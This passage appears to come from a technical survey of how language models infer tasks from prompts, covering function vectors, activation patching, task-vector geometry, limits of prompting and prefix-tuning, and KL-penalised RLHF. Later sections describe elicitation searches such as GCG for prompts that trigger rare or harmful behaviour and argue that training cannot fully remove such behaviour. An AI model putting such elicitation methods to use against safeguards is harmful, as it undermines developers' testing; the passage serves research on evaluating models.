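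Suppose requests to sort are three times as common as requests to reverse. The word "dax" is four times as common in requests to reverse, and "fep" is eight times as common in requests to sort. After "dax" alone, the odds in favour of sorting should be 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, a probability of 0.43. After both words, they should be 3 × 1/4 × 8 = 6, a probability of 0.86. A thousand such words form almost 500,000 pairs, so most would never occur in a training set of moderate size, and a network couldn't have memorised the right odds for them.

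Researchers could then vary the prior and the evidence separately. If they doubled the odds of sorting in the training documents, the network's odds of sorting should double after every instruction, however clear or vague it is. The share of requests that go unanswered in the documents should also predict how often the network responds with another request. A network that learned only the most common task for each word would fail the first check.

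The same set-up could show what instruction tuning does. Researchers would tune the network on answered requests that use only some of the words. If tuning mainly raises the prior for documents in which requests are answered, the log odds of an answer should rise by about the same amount for all wordings, and the odds of sorting versus reversing should not change. If tuning mainly teaches formats, the log odds of an answer should rise much more for requests that resemble the tuning data.

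Nobody knows the prior or the likelihood ratios for a real base model, but one prediction can still be tested. Two independent clues to the same task, such as an instruction and a worked example, should together change the log odds by the sum of their separate effects. Researchers could measure each effect alone, write down the predicted sum, and then test the pair on many tasks and wordings. Success would support the formal claim for instructions but not the mechanistic one, because a network could add the effects of clues without representing any beliefs about the task.

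## How instructions are represented inside the model

If a model infers a hidden task when it reads "Give the capital of this country", we might expect it to have an internal state that represents that task. Bayes' rule doesn't require such a state, but if one exists, researchers should be able to copy it into a prompt with no instruction and see the model do the task anyway. Several groups have tried this, mostly with tasks that have one-word answers.

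### Attention heads and function vectors

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it has read. Each layer updates the list by addition:

new state = old state + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens into a token's state, while the feed-forward network processes each token's state separately. The final state of the last token determines the model's prediction. Activations are the numbers the model computes during these steps.

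Because only attention heads move information between tokens, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched them for information about the task. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model many prompts with examples of one task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that the examples no longer show the task.
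3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record the change in the probability of the right answer. If "dirty" rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the head's causal effect is 0.07.
4. Average these effects over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest ones. For each task, add up the selected heads' average outputs from step 1.

The sum is the task's function vector. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues selected 10 of 448 heads and added the vector to the last token's hidden state in new prompts, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation. It counts only test words that the model gets right when given ten proper examples.

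| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The function vector for antonyms can't contain the answers, since it produces "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big". It also had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that later layers find the antonym. They conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure the model already has. This fits the view of Min and colleagues that examples help a model recover an existing ability, although it doesn't show that every task works this way.

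### Vectors from instructions and from examples

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 50 simple tasks. A larger model wrote up to 200 short and 200 long instructions for each task, such as "Map country names to their capitals", and the researchers used the five that worked best. They replaced the shuffled examples with strings of random tokens, sentences from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. They selected 20 heads in each model.

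Adding an instruction vector to a prompt with no instruction, such as "Q: Egypt A:", raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. So the activations produced when a model reads an instruction can make it do the task on a prompt that lacks the instruction. But the vectors recovered only part of the instructions' effect, as a comparison with the next table shows. The last column gives the number of heads that instructions and examples had in common.

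| Model | No instruction | Five best instructions | Ten examples | Shared heads, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 15% | 71% | 75% | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 11% | 83% | 79% | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13% | 77% | 82% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 8% | 85% | 85% | 4 |

If a model formed the same representation from instructions and examples, we would expect the top 20 heads for each to be mostly the same. Four shared heads is a small overlap, though well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 on average. The effects were also less concentrated for instructions. In the four models in the table, the top 20 heads for examples had average causal effects 2 to 5 times as large as those of the top 20 for instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt engage different, partly overlapping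 mechanisms, but they acknowledge that another method might find a common representation.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, but adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models. Part of the benefit therefore comes from adding a larger vector, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that the two vectors carry different information. The Bayesian account doesn't require a single shared vector. Two clues can favour the same task through different heads, provided that their effects combine in the right proportions, but Davidson and colleagues didn't test the proportions.

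The base models followed good instructions 71 to 77% of the time, which suggests that these tasks don't require post-training, although the paper describes instruction following as requiring it. The labels "Q:" and "A:" probably helped by showing that an answer comes next.

In OLMo-2-7B, post-training raised accuracy with the five best instructions only from 82% to 84%, but it made the vectors noticeably more effective. The vectors improved after instruction tuning and again after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The base model must therefore carry out many instructions by some means that the vectors don't capture well.

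When Davidson and colleagues added a tuned model's instruction vectors to its base model, accuracy rose substantially in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2, almost to the level of the tuned models given the same vectors. This supports the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, because the base models could do the tasks once they had the right activations. However, the two Llama 3.2 models hardly benefited, and the tasks were much simpler than most requests to a chatbot.

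### Why a cause need not be a representation

A function vector that makes a model give antonyms might not represent the concept of an antonym. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and plural, in three formats: English examples, examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common.

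The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar across prompts with the same relation, even when the format differed. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In each of the four models tested, which had 7 to 72 billion weights, the top ten heads for one kind of vector included at most one of the top ten for the other.

They compared the vectors on prompts that gave three antonym pairs, then two English-to-French translations, then a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows which token gained most when they added an antonym vector.

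| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector evidently contains the expected form of the answer as well as the relation. This partly supports the view that models rely heavily on format, but the concept vectors show that models also represent the relation more abstractly. Concept vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors from the matching format, and they did very little in prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues used only examples, so it is unknown whether instruction vectors depend on format as much.

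Adding a vector to a model's activations can show that the vector is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally depends on it. The added vector may be larger than any that occurs in ordinary use, or it may trigger the right procedure in an unusual way. To show that the model normally depends on the vector, researchers would also have to remove its contribution while the model processes an ordinary prompt and find that the behaviour stops. The same limitation applies to activation steering for personas, which Bigelow and colleagues interpret as a change in the prior.

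### What the model stores before it reads the question

In a prompt such as "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color. Flamingo", the model could identify the task at the end of the instruction, or only when it reaches the animal. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, using eight tasks. Some were paired so that the same word appeared with different instructions, such as naming an animal's colour and saying whether it can fly.

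In one experiment, researchers used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a full prompt, an instruction followed by an animal, and saved the hidden states of the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. They then replaced the instruction with a single filler token and overwrote that token's hidden states at one or two layers with the saved ones. If this moves the right answer up the model's ranking of next tokens, the saved states must contain information about the task, and the model must have formed them before it read the animal.

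Copying states moved the right answer up the ranking, and copying them at two layers helped by more than the sum of the separate effects. The researchers measured the reciprocal of the right answer's rank. If the answer ranked 100th with the filler token, 20th after copying at layer 3, 25th after copying at layer 7, and 2nd after copying at both, the reciprocal would rise by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.49 respectively. The "nonlinearity" in the title is this larger combined effect, and the "patches" are presumably the copied states.

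The reciprocal rank exaggerates such effects, because moving from third to first adds 0.67, while moving from 100th to 50th adds only 0.01. However, Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores that the model converts into probabilities. One likely reason is that the question's tokens draw on the instruction at several layers, so a state copied at one layer supplies only part of what they use. Methods that test one component at a time, including the method for finding function vectors, could then miss parts that matter only in combination.

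A simple linear classifier could also identify the task from the saved states, with over 98% accuracy on rephrased instructions in both base and tuned models. Rephrasings often share words such as "animal" and "color", so the accuracy alone doesn't show that the states represent the task. Together with the patching results, though, the result suggests that a base model already distinguishes between instructions and can make some use of the difference.

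To study how the models use these states, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced routes through the attention heads from each prompt token to the answer. The instruction's last token usually had the most routes that favoured the right answer. One exception was the instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The first full stop had the most, which makes sense because the task is already clear by then. Across tasks, the routes used similar heads in early layers and more varied heads in later layers. The researchers conclude that the instruction's representation determines which later circuit processes the question.

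They also claim that the representation can select in this way only after instruction tuning. In the tuned models, effective states occurred at different layers and were more spread out, and in the 7-billion-weight models copying them helped more than in the base model. But copying a base model's own states also improved the ranking of its answers, so tuning seems more likely to strengthen this ability than to create it. The tracing is weaker evidence than the patching because it covered only models with 1 billion weights and involved no intervention. All the prompts put the instruction before the question, while real requests often mix the two.

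### Task vectors and the exact posterior

None of these experiments can show whether a model represents how probable each task is, because nobody knows the right probabilities for natural text. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) avoided this problem in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* by training small transformers on artificial data. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the network had to predict the next roll. The other experiments used linear regression and chains of symbols in which each symbol depends on the one before.

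A task vector here is the average hidden state after long sequences from one task, minus the average over all tasks. Yan and colleagues propose that the hidden state after t tokens is approximately

hₜ ≈ μₜ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

where μₜ is the average state at that position, θ₁ to θ₃ are the task vectors, and ν depends on the current token. The coefficients β are never negative and add up to one. If the network does Bayesian inference in this form, each coefficient should equal the posterior probability of its task.

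Suppose the first die lands on six half the time and each of the other two lands on six a tenth of the time. After two sixes, the posterior probability of the first die is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.93. The hidden state should then contain about 0.93 of the first task vector and about 0.04 of each of the others.

In the middle layers, the coefficients closely followed the exact posterior in all three kinds of data. The researchers also replaced the coefficients with random values, which moved the network's predictions closer to the ones those values should produce. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the symbol chains. When two of the task vectors were swapped in the symbol chains, the divergence was still 0.14, so each vector has to correspond to its own task.

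This is good evidence that these networks are Bayesian in the mechanistic sense, with quantities that behave like beliefs and control the output. However, the result depends on the data. When the sequences contained hidden strings of matching brackets, the task and the last few brackets no longer determined the hidden state, and the task-vector description failed. Yan and colleagues do not establish which kinds of natural text have a structure that fits this description.

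### A second mode for unfamiliar tasks

Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on enough regression problems could solve new ones, while a Bayesian predictor limited to the training tasks could not. Yan and colleagues looked for the difference inside the networks. They trained networks on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and up to 1,024 rare tasks, which made up the rest. Networks trained on few rare tasks behaved like the Bayesian predictor, while those trained on many came closer to a general method, such as predicting each face of a die from how often it has come up so far.

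On new tasks, the hidden states of these more general networks were nearly at right angles to the task vectors for common tasks. The researchers then suppressed either the directions of the task vectors or a separate set of directions important for rare tasks. The table shows how much of the context's benefit each change removed. At 100%, the context no longer helps, and above 100%, predictions are even worse.

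| Data | Task vectors suppressed: common tasks, new tasks | Other directions suppressed: common tasks, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211%, 12% | 4%, 96% |
| Regression | 84%, −1% | 3%, 85% |
| Symbol chains | 132%, 13% | 2%, 100% |

These tests remove something the network normally uses, so they are stronger evidence than adding a vector. They suggest that the theory of Xie and colleagues, which requires a familiar task, can hold for a network that can also learn unfamiliar tasks. Even with 256 rare tasks, the networks for symbol chains behaved like the limited Bayesian when each rare task kept the same share of the training data, so the number of tasks was not the deciding factor. If something similar happens in language models, a common request might engage a stored task while an unusual one engages a more general method, but nobody has shown this for instructions.

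Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion weights, using examples of familiar word tasks such as antonyms and translation. The largest coefficient identified the task no better than chance after one example, but at least 97% of the time after four. On strange tasks, such as turning "cat" into "caT", the hidden states mostly stayed outside the space of the familiar task vectors.

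The results for strange tasks are weak evidence of a second mode, because a familiar task whose vector was missing from the set would probably fall outside that space too. The researchers also note that their evidence from pretrained models is observational.

### Personas without an exact posterior

Yan and colleagues applied the same method to personas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 first-person statements typical of psychopathy, an interest in science or agreeableness, followed by "Another statement about myself:". They made a vector for each persona and fitted the hidden state as a combination of the three. The next table gives the results for the psychopathy statements. Its last row shows how much of the hidden state's variation the three vectors account for, from 0 to 1.

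| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Variation accounted for | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Yan and colleagues present the coefficient as qualitative support for Bayesian inference because it rises with the evidence, as a belief should. But it starts at one third by construction, and a value near 1 at 128 statements is unsurprising because the persona vectors came from prompts of that length. With 16 statements, the vectors account for only 16% of the variation.

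Another of their tests seems to count against reading the coefficient as a posterior. They mixed psychopathy and science statements in prompts of 32, and the psychopathy coefficient rose almost in a straight line with the share of psychopathy statements. If each statement were three times as probable from its own persona as from the other, then after 24 psychopathy and 8 science statements, a Bayesian who expected a single persona would favour psychopathy by 3¹⁶, or about 43 million to one. A straight line gives a coefficient of only about 0.75, as we would expect if the hidden state simply averaged the statements.

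Defenders could reply that the model also assigns probability to mixed characters, such as a psychopath who enjoys science. This is plausible, but then the coefficient would describe the character's traits rather than the probability of each persona. Researchers could test which reading is right by comparing prompts of 8 and 128 statements with the same three-to-one mixture. The coefficient should stay near 0.75 if it measures an average, and move towards 1 if it measures the probability of a single persona.

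## What a prompt cannot make a model do

If a model's weights are fixed and a prompt is only evidence about which task to perform, the prompt can shift probability among the tasks the model has already learned, but it can't add a new one. Some behaviours should then be out of reach however a user words the request. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues worked out which behaviours these are for an ideal Bayesian predictor and tested the answer on small networks. Other researchers have studied the limits of prompts without assuming Bayesian inference, and a few have proved that the right prompt can make a transformer compute anything a computer can.

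### What conditioning allows

Like Xie and colleagues, Genewein and colleagues treat an ideally trained model as a Bayesian predictor whose prior is the mixture of tasks in its training data. Under this view, a prompt affects the model's predictions mainly by changing how much weight the model gives each task.

A prompt is optimal here if it makes the model predict the target data as well as a predictor designed for that data. When the target is a single task from the training mixture, a long enough prompt can always come close to this. It may be impossible for two other kinds of target. The first is a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the mixture, because the model's prior for that task is zero. The second is a combination of tasks, where the model should remain undecided between them until it has seen enough data to tell which one applies. The reason combinations cause trouble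 is less obvious, since the model may have learned every task involved.

### One coin or two

Suppose a model has learned to predict flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a prompt with h heads and t tails, its belief about the bias θ is the distribution Beta(1+h, 1+t), whose density is proportional to

θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ

The logarithm of this density is h log θ + t log(1 − θ), which curves downwards everywhere if the prompt contains any flips. The density therefore has a single peak, at h/(h + t). As with the coins in the martingale test, the forecast for the next flip is (1 + h)/(2 + h + t).

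A prompt containing 20 heads and 80 tails can make a model imitate a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The model's forecast for heads is then 21/102, or about 0.21, and its belief about the coin's probability of heads has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so a few more flips hardly change it. But no prompt can produce the belief that this probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, because that belief has two peaks and a prompt can only produce beliefs with one. The two kinds of belief lead to different forecasts once new flips arrive.

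| Flips after the prompt | Ideal forecast for "0.2 or 0.8" | Model with no prompt | Prompt of 3 heads, 3 tails | Prompt of 20 heads, 80 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Someone who knows that the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 treats six heads in ten flips as strong evidence for 0.8, but the model treats them as evidence for a bias near 0.6. For the model's prediction to start at 0.50, the prompt must contain equal numbers of heads and tails, but each extra pair makes the model more confident that the coin is fair, so its prediction moves away from 0.50 more slowly.

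The result depends on the prior. Genewein and colleagues point out that a model trained only on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 would stay undecided between them after a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails. A prompt can even make a confident model undecided. If 999 coins in a thousand are fair and the other always lands tails, ten tails in a row raise the probability that the coin is the tails-only one from 0.001 to about 0.51. However, typical prompts narrow a model's beliefs, and only atypical ones widen them.

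Genewein and colleagues also describe richer priors that remove the limit. In one, the prompt is a series of longer and longer samples from the target, and the training mixture includes sources that start afresh at each sample. They call these constructions somewhat artificial and unrelated to how developers pretrain large models. This may be too cautious for web text, because many documents contain tables with a row for each coin, patient or football match. A model trained on such documents might learn from the earlier rows that each new coin is one of two kinds. Genewein and colleagues also consider a universal predictor, which gives some prior probability to every process a computer could simulate. For any such process, some prompt can bring the predictor close to it, but nobody knows whether a short prompt would be enough or a very long one would be needed.

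### Learned vectors in place of words

Genewein and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer with one attention layer on series of 100 flips from random coins. They then looked for a prefix (a short sequence placed before the input) that would adapt each network to a new target. They tried all 64 sequences of six real flips. They also tried soft prompting, which replaces the prefix's tokens with vectors and trains those vectors while the network's weights stay fixed.

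When the target was a single coin of bias 0.2, no sequence of six flips was good enough. The theory predicts this, because one head and five tails give a forecast of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.14, which is still very uncertain. Six learned vectors brought both networks to the best possible performance. Both networks also predicted well, with only minor losses, for up to 200 flips, although the vectors had been trained on series of 50.

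Real tokens can put a network only into states that some series of flips would produce. In these networks, one main direction of the internal state tracked the number of flips and another tracked the ratio of heads to tails. Learned vectors can take values other than the two inputs that stand for heads and tails, so they can move the state to places that no short series of flips could reach. The extra dimensions probably matter, because learned vectors reached the best performance when they had 128 numbers, the size of the network's internal representation of a token, but not when they had two, the size of its raw input.

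With "0.2 or 0.8" as the target, soft prompting improved the predictions but fell short of the ideal, even with 25 vectors. Training all the weights reached the ideal in both networks. LoRA, which adds a small trainable change to the weights, also reached it in the transformer, the only network it was used on.

The Bayesian theory doesn't strictly predict this failure, because no training task could have produced the learned vectors as evidence. The vectors' effects can depart far from the theory. When Genewein and colleagues applied soft prompting to a transformer with random weights, which had learned no tasks, it came fairly close to the ideal for the two-coin target. Its predictions deteriorated rapidly after 50 flips, and the same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. The pretrained networks' failure may therefore have as much to do with how training organised their states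 as with the rule for updating beliefs.

### What a prefix changes inside an attention head

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reached a similar limit by analysing the transformer itself. They concentrated on prefix-tuning, which places learned vectors before the input at every layer and so can do at least as much as soft prompting or ordinary words. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens it can see, in shares that add up to one. A prefix takes some of the attention and reduces all the other shares by the same factor. If "tomato" gave 60% of its attention to "salad" and 30% to "bread", and the prefix takes half, the shares become 30% and 15%. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "bread". With a prefix of one vector, the head's output becomes

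new output = a × v + (1 − a) × old output

where a is the share of attention that the prefix takes and v is a fixed vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix can push the output towards v, but it can't make the head look for something different in the input. Training the weights can do that.

Petrov and colleagues compared prefix-tuning with further training of the weights, using a small transformer that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Its attention head attended to the smallest numbers first. Further training taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning failed because the head still attended mainly to the zeros, the smallest numbers. They conclude that prefixes can elicit skills from pretraining and combine them to solve some similar new tasks, but may not be able to teach a task that needs a new attention pattern.

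The equation is exact only when the prefix leaves the head's other inputs unchanged, as in the first layer. In later layers, the tokens' states carry the effects of the prefix, so the relative shares can change too. A workshop abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called these methods "strictly less expressive" than full training of the weights, but the later version softened this to "potentially less expressive".

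*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in real language models, but prefix-tuning still performed badly. It concludes that fixed attention isn't the reason. The two findings may be compatible, since a prefix that takes half of the attention changes the pattern greatly without changing any ratio in the first layer. But if the attention in later layers does change, the sorting example is a less reliable guide to large models.

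Petrov and colleagues also use a counting argument to explain why learned vectors can do more than words. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and a prompt, input and output of one token each, there are 10¹⁰ possible rules for turning inputs into outputs, but the ten possible prompts can select at most ten of them. One learned vector can select any of the rules in a transformer designed to read the rule from the vector. The limit on words also applies at realistic sizes. With a vocabulary of 50,000, ten tokens carry at most 156 bits, so they can't specify a task whose complexity, given the model, exceeds 156 bits.

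### Which outputs are reachable

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft, offers a way to study prompts without assuming that they are evidence about tasks. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the text a model must continue as the starting state, x₀, and the prompt placed before it as the control input, u. The model always writes its most probable next token. The reachable set for prompts of up to k tokens is then

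Rᵏ(x₀) = { y : some u of at most k tokens makes the model continue u + x₀ with y }

A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text. Since that is impossible to check, Bhargava and colleagues use a statistical version. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset if at most a share ε of the desired outputs cannot be reached with a prompt of k tokens or fewer.

They proved a bound for a single attention layer. For each token i of the starting text, let dᵢ be the size of the part of its output, with no prompt, that points away from the desired direction. The desired output is unreachable with k prompt tokens if, for any i,

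dᵢ > k γᵢ

where γᵢ limits how much one prompt token can offset. It grows with the size of the layer's weights and of the vectors in the prompt, and it shrinks when the starting text attracts more attention. With dᵢ = 12 and γᵢ = 3, three tokens can offset at most 9, so no three-token prompt works. Four tokens might or might not be enough, because the condition can only rule outputs out. It also applies to one layer, while a language model has dozens.

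The experiments searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon and Llama models with 7 to 40 billion weights write a particular token after a passage from Wikipedia.

| Desired next token | Share for which the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The real next token in the passage | Over 97%, all models |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | At least 85%, all models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46%, Falcon-7b |

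A few prompt tokens sometimes turned one of the least probable next tokens into the most probable one. The search for such prompts succeeded in 46% of cases, and in those cases the prompt's length was only weakly related to how improbable the token had been. The figures are lower limits, since a better search might find more prompts.

### Whether the results conflict

Making a model write one chosen word is very different from making it match the belief "0.2 or 0.8" in the coin example. Even an ideal Bayesian predictor of web text would write "pelican" after a prompt that repeated the word often enough, but matching the belief requires the right forecast after every possible series of later flips. Bhargava and colleagues list control of a model's whole output distribution as an open problem, and the coin example is a case where such control fails.

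Other theorems are harder to reconcile with these limits. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved that a learned prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt. But in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a limit for prompts made of real tokens. If the prompt's length may grow only as a power of the answers' length, then for some lists of questions no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers.

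| Work | Model | Prompt | Goal | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Ideal Bayesian predictor | Real tokens | Match a whole distribution | Only for some targets |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Trained language models | Up to ten real tokens | Write one chosen token | Often |
| Petrov and colleagues, 2023 | Any given transformer | Learned vectors | New attention pattern in a layer | No, if the layer's other inputs are fixed |
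| Petrov and colleagues, 2024 | A suitable transformer | Learned vectors | Any continuous function | Yes, approximately |
| *Ask, and it shall be given* | A suitable transformer | Real tokens | Any computable function | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Every transformer of a standard type | Real tokens, limited length | Every set of answers, of any length | No |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of model. The positive theorems show that a suitable transformer exists, much as a computer exists that can run any program, but they don't show that a model trained on web text is one. The Bayesian theory also allows for such a model, since its universal predictor can imitate any computable process after a suitable prompt.

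Yu and colleagues likewise say that their result doesn't contradict the others, because those proofs use learned vectors or specially constructed transformers. But their own theorem covers every transformer of their type, including specially constructed ones, so this doesn't fully explain the difference from *Ask, and it shall be given*. The difference probably comes from technical assumptions. In their transformers, every token always gets some attention, so a very long prompt leaves little for the question. They prove that with a long enough prompt, a model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. They don't specify how long the prompt must be, so the required length may exceed that of any prompt in use.

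Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt hardly changes the average error per token over a long answer. A prompt can still determine the language of the whole answer, because an instruction such as "Answer in French" can have most of its effect on the first few words. Suppose it raises the probability of a French first word from 0.001 to 0.9. After a few French words, the model would probably continue in French even without the instruction. The log probability of a thousand-token French answer then rises by about 6.8, which is less than 0.01 per token.

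### Searching among beliefs instead of prompts

The Bayesian account also suggests a way to find effective prompts. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), the aim is elicitation, which means finding a prompt that makes a model behave in a specified way. Developers need such methods because testing can miss the one prompt that triggers harmful behaviour. (Behavior Expectation Bounds, a theory of whether training can rule out such prompts, also treats a model as a mixture.) Baker and colleagues search for the belief that would produce the behaviour, then for a prompt that would produce the belief. For coin flips, their method works as follows:

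1. Let the network generate 5,000 long series with no prompt. The share of heads in each series gives one coin from the network's prior.
2. Score each coin by how well its flips would fit the desired behaviour.
3. Choose a share of heads for the prompt, and weight each coin by how probable it makes a prompt drawn with that share. For six flips with 90% heads, a coin with bias 0.8 gets a weight of (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)⁶, or 0.16, and a coin with bias 0.2 gets 0.0003.
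4. Adjust the share to raise the weighted average score, then round it to an actual series of flips.

The network runs only in the first step, so the same 5,000 coins can be reused for any number of desired behaviours. The standard alternative, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), must run the network at every step as it swaps tokens in the prompt.

One test of what a prompt can't elicit treats the two symbols as opening and closing brackets and asks for four symbols that form a balanced sequence. Only "(())" and "()()" qualify, so a coin that gives an opening bracket with probability p succeeds with probability 2p²(1 − p)². This is at most 1/8, and no mixture of coins can do better than the best coin. For the prior that Baker and colleagues used, which favours very biased coins, an ideal predictor would succeed 4.7% of the time with no prompt and 12.0% after 25 brackets of each kind. With prompts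 of 50 symbols, every method they tried reached about 12%, which is nearly the most the prior allowed but still means the network failed about seven times in eight.

In a second network, the next symbol could depend on the previous one, so its prior included tasks in which the brackets alternate. GCG found 50-symbol prompts that succeeded 61% of the time on average, while the new method's prompts succeeded about 2% of the time or less. With six symbols, though, the new method's best version found the best of all 64 prompts in every run. Baker and colleagues don't show that the method's final step, which turns the optimised probabilities into an actual prompt, finds the best prompt. A single wrong symbol could matter a great deal, because if an alternating prompt ends in "(", the next symbol is likely to be ")", and no balanced sequence starts with ")". When the goal was to match a target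 process, the new method did better than GCG on the second network at both lengths, but the results on the coin network were mixed.

None of these tests used a target like "0.2 or 0.8". Their score for matching a target also rises when the flips are likely under that target, whether or not the prompted network reproduces the target's uncertainty. A prompt that settled on the 0.8 coin could therefore score well on such a target, so a high score would not show that a prompt had overcome the two-coin limit.

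### From ideal predictors to large models

Genewein and colleagues caution that the Bayesian view can't describe everything that happens in large models. Limited data and capacity, imperfect training and unusual inputs can all make a model depart from the ideal. But they argue that limits that apply even to an ideal predictor hold at any scale, and that models will come closer to the ideal as they improve. The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because they could solve problems outside their training mixture. Such a network still has limits, but they depend on how it generalises and can't be inferred from the list of its training tasks.

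The theory is also hard to apply when nobody can list the tasks. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to say what counts as substantially new for a model trained on a large part of the web. Baker and colleagues tested only networks with two symbols and continuations of four symbols, and they expect real transformers to fit the theory loosely at best. Bhargava and colleagues left out longer outputs, including reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model reads that reasoning as it continues, so the reasoning steers the answer along with the user's prompt.

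Prompts seem to be very effective for everyday requests. Lin and colleagues' thousand-token prompt made some base models about as helpful as their tuned versions. When no prompt seems to work, it is hard to tell whether one exists. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Genewein and colleagues could try all 64 of their six-flip prompts, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, so a failed search in a language model is only weak evidence that no prompt would work.

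## What training cannot rule out

A prompt can't add a behaviour that a model has never learned. Developers often want training to remove a behaviour that the model has learned, such as ignoring part of a request. The usual objective in reinforcement learning makes such behaviour rarer but doesn't remove it. Under stronger assumptions, some prompt can provably bring the rare behaviour back.

### The best model under a KL penalty

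Let π be the tuned model, π₀ the reference model (the model before reinforcement learning) and r(y) the reward for a response y. For a single prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the second sum is the KL divergence of π from π₀ and λ is the KL coefficient. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best model would always give the one response with the highest score. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Suppose three French translations score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.95. With no penalty, the first gets all the probability. If λ is 0.1 and the reference model finds them equally likely, they get 40%, 36% and 24%.

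These percentages follow from a formula for the best model, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives step by step. At the maximum, no small shift of probability between responses can raise J. With a constant μ to keep the probabilities adding up to one, this requires, for every response,

r(y) − λ (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + μ = 0

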